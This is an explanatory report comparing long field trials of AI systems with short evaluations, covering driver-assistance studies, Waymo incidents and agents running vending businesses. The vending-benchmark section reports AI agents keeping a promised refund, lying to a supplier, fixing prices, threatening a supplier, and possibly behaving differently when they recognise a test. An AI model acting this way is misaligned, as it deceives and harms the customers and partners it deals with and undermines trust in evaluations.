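# What long field trials of AI systems reveal that short evaluations miss

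## What short evaluations measure and what time adds

A field trial of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a study of its ordinary use, with real users and real consequences, over days to months. Researchers have run field trials of household robots, driver-assistance systems, chatbots and software that does office work. Most organisations that build or buy AI rely on quicker evidence, such as static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short-term testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that these reveal little about how a system performs once people depend on it. Quick tests and field trials of the same system can produce different results, partly because some failures take time to appear.

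### Short evaluations, field trials and live-in trials

A short evaluation lasts minutes or hours for each participant. It may be a benchmark, in which researchers give a system a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results; a simulation, in which software simulates the road, the customer or the patient; or a single laboratory session with a human volunteer.

In a typical field trial, a town council might put a chatbot on its website for a month to answer questions about rubbish collection, while researchers read the transcripts and count missed bin collections. Residents use the chatbot when they need it. A live-in trial is a field trial in which the system stays in a person's home, car, workplace or place of care throughout. For example, a family might keep a talking kitchen assistant on the counter for two months, with a researcher visiting every fortnight.

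A study's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it is a long field trial or a short evaluation. The US standards agency's pilot programme for assessing AI risks included a stage called "field testing" (NIST, 2025), but its sessions were short evaluations in both length and consequences. Testers chatted with an application about a television series, a meal or a trip until they felt they had the information they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire. One item asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but none covered how the meal turned out.

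### The first live-in laboratories

Live-in studies of this kind grew out of research on ubiquitous computing, the idea of building computers and sensors into everyday surroundings. In 1999 a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology was building a house for such studies. In *The Aware Home*, Kidd, Orr and colleagues planned two identical living spaces, so that they could run controlled experiments and people could live on one floor while researchers worked on the other. They expected students from the project to move in first, and hoped later for a family or elderly occupants, whose feedback would be more realistic. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in July 2004 with the PlaceLab, an apartment where volunteers lived for days or weeks among hundreds of sensors. In *Using a Live-In Laboratory for Ubiquitous Computing Research*, Intille, Larson and colleagues explain that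 simulated rooms and short stays had severely limited the range of behaviour they could observe. One volunteer was embarrassed that the cameras had recorded her falling asleep in front of the television, and marked the recording for deletion. By the end of her stay she wanted to delete only the audio of some personal phone calls.

Living in a borrowed apartment still changes how people behave, as Intille and colleagues acknowledge. They saw the PlaceLab as a bridge between the laboratory and larger studies in people's own homes. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave robotic vacuum cleaners to 30 households and followed them at home for six months. They chose this design because moving people into an unnatural setting, or wiring up only one or two houses, would have defeated the aim of the study.

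### Four reasons a failure may need time

Some systems accumulate a history as people use them. Suppose a father tells a kitchen assistant on the first evening that his daughter cannot eat nuts. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that generates text and can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. After six weeks of recipes and shopping lists, the father's warning has dropped out of the window, and the assistant suggests a peanut sauce. In a half-hour laboratory session, the warning would have stayed in the window throughout.

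A user's history can also change a system's answers without any forgetting. Standard benchmarks put each question to a model that has no memory of earlier conversations. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared this with the replies that 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini got when they entered 13 prompts in their own accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared 93% of the time without memory and 35% of the time in the users' accounts. Personal history may not explain the whole gap, because a consumer app also differs from the bare model in other ways, such as the developer's standing instructions. But when Wang and colleagues gave the memoryless models written profiles of imaginary users, the recommendations tended to vary even more than in the real accounts, so personal information alone can evidently produce that much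 variation. The study was a short evaluation, with one sitting per participant, but it used accounts that already had a history, much like the later practice of copying real histories into tests.

People also change as they use a system. Suppose a bookkeeper starts using software that reads invoices and gets one figure in 500 wrong. In the first week she checks every figure against the paper. By the tenth week, having found almost no errors, she only glances at the total, and a wrong figure reaches the tax return. A test of the software alone would show no difference between the two weeks, because its accuracy hasn't changed.

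People can also behave differently when a system is new, then change back as they get used to it. Researchers call this a novelty effect, which Sung and colleagues define as a first response to a technology, as opposed to the patterns of use that persist once it stops being new. Field researchers have measured these effects fading in homes and schools. A single session takes place while the system is still new, so people may use the system more and watch it more carefully than they will later.

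Other failures are rare. A front-door lock that opens to a spoken command might mistake a line of television dialogue for its owner's voice once in several hundred hours. This can happen without any change in the lock or the owner if the lock and the television run together for long enough.

Finally, other people and physical surroundings affect how a system works. A speaker might remind an elderly man to take his tablets and wait for him to say yes. One Sunday his visiting daughter says "yes" into her phone in the next room, and the speaker records a dose that nobody took. A laboratory could have staged this scene in five minutes, but only if someone had thought of it. Over weeks in a real home, such situations arise without a designer having to think of them. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests,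 interpret answers and adapt a system to their own purposes, and they argue that most evaluation treats this variety as noise to remove. They compare benchmarks to clinical trials. A trial can show that a drug works under controlled conditions, but a planner who wants to know how an infection will spread in one city's schools needs other evidence.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The longer a system runs without failing, the lower the failure rate we can infer, and this relationship can be calculated. Suppose a system fails in any given hour with probability p, independently of other hours. The chance of n hours with no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when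 p is small, the upper 95% bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications. A complication that has not occurred in 300 patients may still have a true risk of 1 in 100.

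If thirty people each use a device for one hour in a laboratory and nothing goes wrong, the study rules out only failure rates above 1 in 10 hours. A device that failed on average once every 20 hours, or about every three weeks in a home that used it for an hour a day, would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting through the study without a failure. If thirty homes each used the device for an hour a day for eight weeks, the trial would cover 30 × 56 = 1,680 hours, and a result of no failures would rule out rates above 1 in 560 hours. The device that fails once every 20 hours would fail about 84 times in that trial.

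Dangerous failures can be far rarer than this. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the time for ten thousand cars at six weeks. Having many users in parallel can therefore reveal rare failures sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to observe the effects of accumulated history and changing habits, since ten thousand people who each use an assistant for one hour provide no evidence about anyone's eighth week.

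The figure of 1 in 560 also depends on the hours being independent, and hours in the same home are not. They share a floor plan, voices and a wireless network. If the device works in that home in the first hour, it will probably work in the fortieth, so the fortieth hour adds less information than a first hour in another home. Thompson (2022) describes the same problem in medical trials that assign whole groups of people, called clusters, to a treatment. Observations from one cluster resemble each other, and an analysis that ignores this produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

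A common correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. With 56 hours per home and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 6.5. The 1,680 hours are then equivalent to about 258 independent hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 560 hours to about 1 in 86. In the extreme case, failure depends entirely on the home, as it might if the device failed only in houses with a certain kind of staircase. Eight weeks in thirty homes would then amount to thirty observations, and a record with no failures would rule out only failures that affect more than one home in ten.

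Fewer hours of a trial also count when a failure takes time to build up. If the kitchen assistant can forget the nut allergy only after five weeks of conversation, only the last three weeks can reveal the failure. That leaves 630 hours and a bound of 1 in 210, even if those hours are independent.

What carries over from one attempt to the next can matter even more for agents, AI systems that take actions with tools such as email or a web browser. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analysed tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task made up of several steps. In one of their cases, the task has four steps, testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all forty attempts. They then calculate how many attempts in actual use this record can cover while keeping the chance of the agent completing the task at or below 1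 in 100. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed. They also show that a hidden common cause can make the calculation understate the risk. Suppose an agent passes both steps of a two-step task when some unseen condition is present, and fails both otherwise. If the condition is present in a tenth of cases, the true risk is 1 in 10, but treating the steps as independent gives 1 in 100.

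### What short evaluations do better

When a test needs no human participants, researchers can repeat it far more times than any field trial could. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests of language models on templates for school mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million. All the models had error rates well below 1%, so they would look tied on an ordinary benchmark, but the larger evaluation revealed differences. On one template, gpt-oss-20b-low failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614% of the time. Where a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate was 0.00053%, or about 1 in 190,000.

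*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur often enough to matter after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore extrapolate from a small set of queries, estimating the probability that each one produces a harmful output, even if none has appeared so far. They then take the ten riskiest queries, fit a line to how risk rises towards the extreme, and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

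This method substantially addresses the problem of rare events without a long trial, but it assumes that the queries in the test and the queries in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial release can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time. The method therefore cannot forecast what happens when a user's requests drift over two months or an assistant's memory fills up.

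Short evaluations also make comparison easier. Suppose a school tries a tutoring chatbot for a term, and in the fourth week the developer replaces the underlying model as examinations begin. Pupils start using the chatbot less. The new model may be worse, or the pupils may be busy revising. The examinations are a confounder, something that changed at the same time as the thing under study and could explain the result instead. In a laboratory, researchers can assign pupils at random to the old or new model in the same week and hold everything else steady. With a benchmark, another team can also run the identical test a year later on a different system. Ho and colleagues say that benchmark metrics are standardised, scalable and reproducible across models, teams and time, but that a score loses its meaning when the test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

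Labor, participant dropout and cost also limit how much a study can measure. Sung and colleagues made 149 home visits to follow 30 households. Wang and colleagues kept to 13 prompts because participants in their pilot dropped out of longer surveys. For a benchmark of 514 questions, they used simulated users because of the cost.

Simulated crashes also don't injure anyone. According to RAND, allowing driverless vehicles onto the road before they are quite as safe as human drivers might help developers improve them faster and save more lives overall, but it would mean more crashes at the start.

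## Cars: a month with partial automation, and driverless taxis in daily service

A car with partial automation steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The driver's job is much like that of the bookkeeper who checks software for a rare mistake. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent such cars to volunteers for a month at a time and filmed them driving to see whether they paid less attention as they got used to the system. A driverless taxi has no driver whose habits can change, but its operator changes the software, the cars meet rare conditions, and one event can affect hundreds of them at once.

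### Volvo drivers over four weeks

For the first trial, researchers recruited 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The researchers used the video to measure how often drivers took both hands off the wheel or turned to something else, such as a phone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported little or no difference at first between driving with and without automation. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start.

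The researchers then found errors in their coding of the Volvo video. They recoded all of it and dropped the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks. In the corrected results, the ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues also found that drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021).

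IIHS added in its correction that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. But *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 17 for a different comparison, between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second half of the month. With Pilot Assist, the odds of hands-free driving rose about 9.5 times from the first half to the second.

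*Rinse and repeat* covers those ten drivers and 19 more, all in the same two Volvos. A dealer had twice updated the cars' software during routine maintenance, without the researchers asking for it. After the June 2017 update, the automatic steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and curves. The July 2018 update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, with a red icon and repeating tones. The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups by software version.

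Each driver had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as their own for four weeks. Analysts reviewed the footage and noted when a driver was handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for things. They included only highway driving at more than 25 miles per hour in adequate light, which left about 139 hours and 8,600 miles. The table gives the share of that time drivers spent distracted in one of these ways.

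| Drivers | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Total hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| After the first update (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers who had the car before the second update were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the next two weeks. An evaluation in the first few days might have suggested that the system made people more careful. The nine drivers who had the car after both updates were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, so a short evaluation of that group could have caught the problem.

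The later drivers had newer software and training that stressed the benefits of automation, while the earlier drivers heard more about its limits. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week. Any of these differences could explain the result. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may become distracted sooner.

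The hours of use support this explanation. In the usable footage from the first fortnight, the nine drivers with the newest software used Pilot Assist for a total of 18 hours, an average of two hours each. The ten drivers before the updates used it for a total of 1.6 hours, an average of about ten minutes each. If people need an hour or so to relax with the system, most of the frequent users would have relaxed within days, and comparing fortnights would not show the change.

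### What a sample of ten can show

Some of these figures are based on very little time using Pilot Assist. The ten drivers with the first update used it for 0.6 hours in weeks 3 and 4, so their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. One driver eating lunch could account for much of it. For the drivers before the updates, hands-free driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time, but the 6.2% is less than four minutes.

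The estimates are correspondingly uncertain. For the drivers before the updates, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 3.3, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change. For the drivers with the first update, the odds rose by a factor of 4.4, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.8.

The mix of people using the system may also have changed. Reagan and colleagues note that some drivers probably tried the automation cautiously, decided against it and stopped. If the cautious drivers stop, the average driver still using Pilot Assist in week 4 will be less cautious, even if no individual driver has become less cautious.

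These trials show that ordinary drivers, left alone with the system, start doing things its makers tell them not to do. They can't show how large the change would be in the wider population. As Reagan and colleagues point out, two early simulator studies had already suggested that automatic steering could leave drivers less ready to take over, so short evaluations had identified the danger. The field trials added evidence that it can develop in less than a month.

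### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

Carmakers try to prevent this with attention reminders, but drivers can get used to those too. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. For a month, cameras filmed the driver's face and seat, the display and the road, and other equipment recorded the car's data.

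At the time, Tesla's Autopilot used small forces on the steering wheel or the use of certain controls as signs that a driver was attentive. If it detected neither, the display showed a silent reminder. If the driver did not respond, tones sounded, and finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues call any alert beyond the silent reminder an escalation.

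| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalations per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers had evidently learned how long they could look away or let go of the wheel before the alerts became unpleasant. By the fourth week they triggered 26% more silent reminders per mile than in the first, but 64% fewer escalations. They also ended each reminder slightly sooner. In the seconds around a silent reminder, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in week 1. They also spent more of that time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

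Drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor, which didn't measure whether they were watching the road. A carmaker who counted only escalations would still conclude that the safeguard was working better every week. The safeguard did shorten each lapse, which may matter because longer lapses carry more risk of a crash. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that if a system trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

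The reminders are an imperfect measure of inattention. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so they can't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. Because both the car and Autopilot were new to the drivers, the study could not separate the effects of getting used to each.

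One driver produced 12 of the 16 lockouts. Another had two, two had one each, and ten had none. The other drivers' four lockouts are too few to show a weekly trend, so the steady fall from nine to one largely reflects one person learning. The video was clear enough to check nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those the driver's hands were on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. So even for the driver with 12, lockouts don't simply mean long stretches with no hands on the wheel.

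One such driver in 14 is about 7%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 3. Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any, so finding even one such driver was informative. Closed-course experiments had already shown that some people ignore the alerts long enough to trigger a slowdown. The month on the road showed that one person did this repeatedly, and that three of the four drivers who had lockouts tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards.

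### The same drive, six weeks later

University of Utah researchers combined a controlled test with a field trial. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023) describes how 30 people with no experience of vehicle automation drove a test route, took the car home for six to eight weeks and then repeated the test. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used five car models, including two Teslas and a Cadillac, on two interstate highways near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy and the other curved.

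During each test, drivers responded to a signal while driving. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their attention. Drivers had a higher workload with automation than without it, which the researchers took as a sign that they may have been paying more attention to the road. After the weeks at home, the workload with automation had fallen, but only on the less demanding highway. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same pattern, so this result depends on the response task. The higher workload could instead mean that supervising an unfamiliar system is tiring.

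A test of new users would therefore have missed the decline on easy roads, where drivers mostly use partial automation. Because the researchers repeated the same test on the same people, they could measure the change more directly than by only filming ordinary trips. The drawback is that drivers knew they were in an experiment both times.

At home, drivers used automation more than 70% of the time. As the weeks went by, they set off more system warnings and did more things unrelated to driving. The increase in these unrelated activities did not differ clearly between automated and manual driving, and the researchers concluded that people might have become comfortable multitasking in that car. In the Boston data, distraction during manual driving also rose in the second fortnight among the Volvo drivers with the newest software. Some of the apparent growth in trust in automation may therefore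 be familiarity with a borrowed car, and only a comparison with manual driving can separate the two.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver in several US cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The fault arose only from the combination of the older features and the new predictions, which could lead a car that had stopped for a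 school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. After validating a fix, Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

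A simulated bus with its stop arm out would take seconds to set up, and the fault could appear without any one car running for weeks. But the fault occurred only in certain encounters, and a large fleet in daily service had far more of these than its developers had thought to test. A long trial that ended in August would also have missed the fault, because the update came later.

The school district was less confident in the correction. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure them about its updates. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in these five may not yet have received the correction. The district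 demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company refused, saying its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

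This comparison favours the driverless car, which did stop at first. The car would probably have passed a test of its software alone, because the wrong answer came from a person. In ordinary service, the system also includes the people who answer the car's queries.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the new software. Most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate has dropped, because vehicles with the fault were on the road for only about two months before the correction, and much more time has passed since. Comparing the rates would require the number of school-bus encounters in each period.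 St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

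This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Cars stood at junctions where traffic was already disorderly. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

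The delay can grow quickly when many cars share the same assistants. Suppose a company has 800 cars and ten assistants, who can together answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends a request every two hours, or 400 an hour in total, and an assistant is usually free at once. During a blackout, each car needs another answer after ten minutes of driving. With 800 cars sharing 1,200 answers an hour, each car gets one every 40 minutes on average, so it drives for ten minutes and then waits for 30. A test of one car at one dark junction would have shown a wait of about 30 seconds.

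At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had for each car, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The requests were a safeguard for individual cars, but they became a source of failure as the fleet grew.

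Waymo had 829 vehicles driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles. Waymo cautions that its count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Without a count for an ordinary Saturday, it is hard to tell how many stops the blackout added. The cars also got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

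The failures seriously affected people who had not agreed to take part in testing driverless cars. The SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo's representative had earlier told the state commission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

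Outside experts mostly blamed the organisation of the service. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called the event an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not seem to have failed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow faster than a shortage of assistants would. If one car is blocking six others, its request should come first, but a system that treats each car separately cannot detect this.

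Smith also argued that the event was foreseeable. He and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and in 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such scenarios. A simulation of the whole fleet with a fixed number of assistants could probably have revealed the weakness in an afternoon. Waymo has since added automatic alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out district so that cars there need less confirmation.

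More ordinary driving would have been a slow way to find the problem. A fleet of 829 cars can cover a lot of miles in an evening, but a citywide blackout affects every car at once, so it counts as a single observation. Having many users at the same time helps reveal independent failures, but it helps much less with a shared event like this.

### Floods, crashes and miles

Some faults can go unnoticed for years until the right conditions occur. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted driving in places at risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been on the road for about four years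 before the company identified it, whereas the school-bus fault had appeared within weeks of a software update.

These failures don't show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously, and the company says it is improving road safety. That distance is still too short to compare death rates, according to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Crashes with injuries are far more common, so researchers can compare those rates much sooner, as long as the human figures come from similar streets, speeds and weather.

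The evidence of a benefit is weaker for partial automation. Field tests suggest that adaptive cruise control may make driving safer, but IIHS found no similar benefit in field tests or insurance claims when carmakers added lane centring. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation or without it. Distraction should matter less while the car is steering, but drivers may offset this by being distracted more often. Reagan and colleagues filmed 8,600 miles of driving, which is far too little to settle the question by counting crashes.

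Crash rates also leave out failures that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo's school-bus recall involved no collisions, so a crash database would not include the incident in Austin in which a car drove on while a student was still in the road. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

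## AI agents running office shops, a store and a café

When an AI agent runs a shop, unsold stock from a bad order in the first week may still be on the shelf in the tenth. The agent must track what it has bought, promised and charged, and that record soon outgrows its context window. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems for safety, began studying the problem in early 2025 with a simulated vending machine. It then put agents in charge of real businesses, first a small fridge in an office and later a store and a café with human staff.

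### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched the web for wholesalers, emailed them orders, set prices and collected the cash. A second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined sales. For each product, the formula started from a normal price and a normal level of sales, reduced sales if the agent charged more than the normal price, and adjusted for the weekday, month, weather and range of products on offer.

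Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash, including any still in the machine, plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. An agent can build up months of history in five to ten hours of real time, so Vending-Bench is a short evaluation of a long task. It has no real customers who might get used to the agent or start haggling.

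The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a final $2,218 over five runs. A human volunteer who played for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that collapsed.

The collapses often began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the arrival date given in a wholesaler's email, the agent assumed the goods had been delivered, although they might arrive later that day. Its instruction to fill the machine then produced an error. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats over goods that had already arrived, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay.

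The agent could keep notes, but it saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history. To test whether lost memory caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's history reached that limit with the day the model stopped selling. The correlation across nine models was only 0.17, and they concluded that memory limits did not explain the breakdowns. But that figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Neither correlation shows whether lost memory was the cause, because a model that sends more messages per simulated day will reach the limit and stop selling in fewer days.

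An experiment with GPT-4o mini provided better evidence, since agents with a 60,000-token memory did worse than agents with a 10,000-token memory. The delivery mistake can also be explained without forgetting, because the agent had usually received the email only a few days before.

### A full year, and how agents earn their money

The second version of the simulation covers a year. An agent's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

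TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business better than its rivals* gives final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a more recent test. Several machines competed in that test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year with one machine, though this is a calculation, not a score a person achieved.

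*AutoVend* (2026) notes in a review of such benchmarks that an agent's final balance reveals little about why it succeeded or failed. The balance also doesn't distinguish honest profits from dishonest ones. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier, saying that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In a competition with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to start fixing prices.

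Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics, so the problem had returned in a newer model. The same models might be more honest with real suppliers, since a model may behave differently when it treats its situation as a test.

### Project Vend: a month in the office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried the idea on real customers by giving Claude Sonnet 3.7 a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

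The customers were Anthropic employees who, unlike the simulated buyers, could bargain and make odd requests. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, then bought a large number and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also handed out discount codes, applied them to prices it had already quoted and gave some goods away. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

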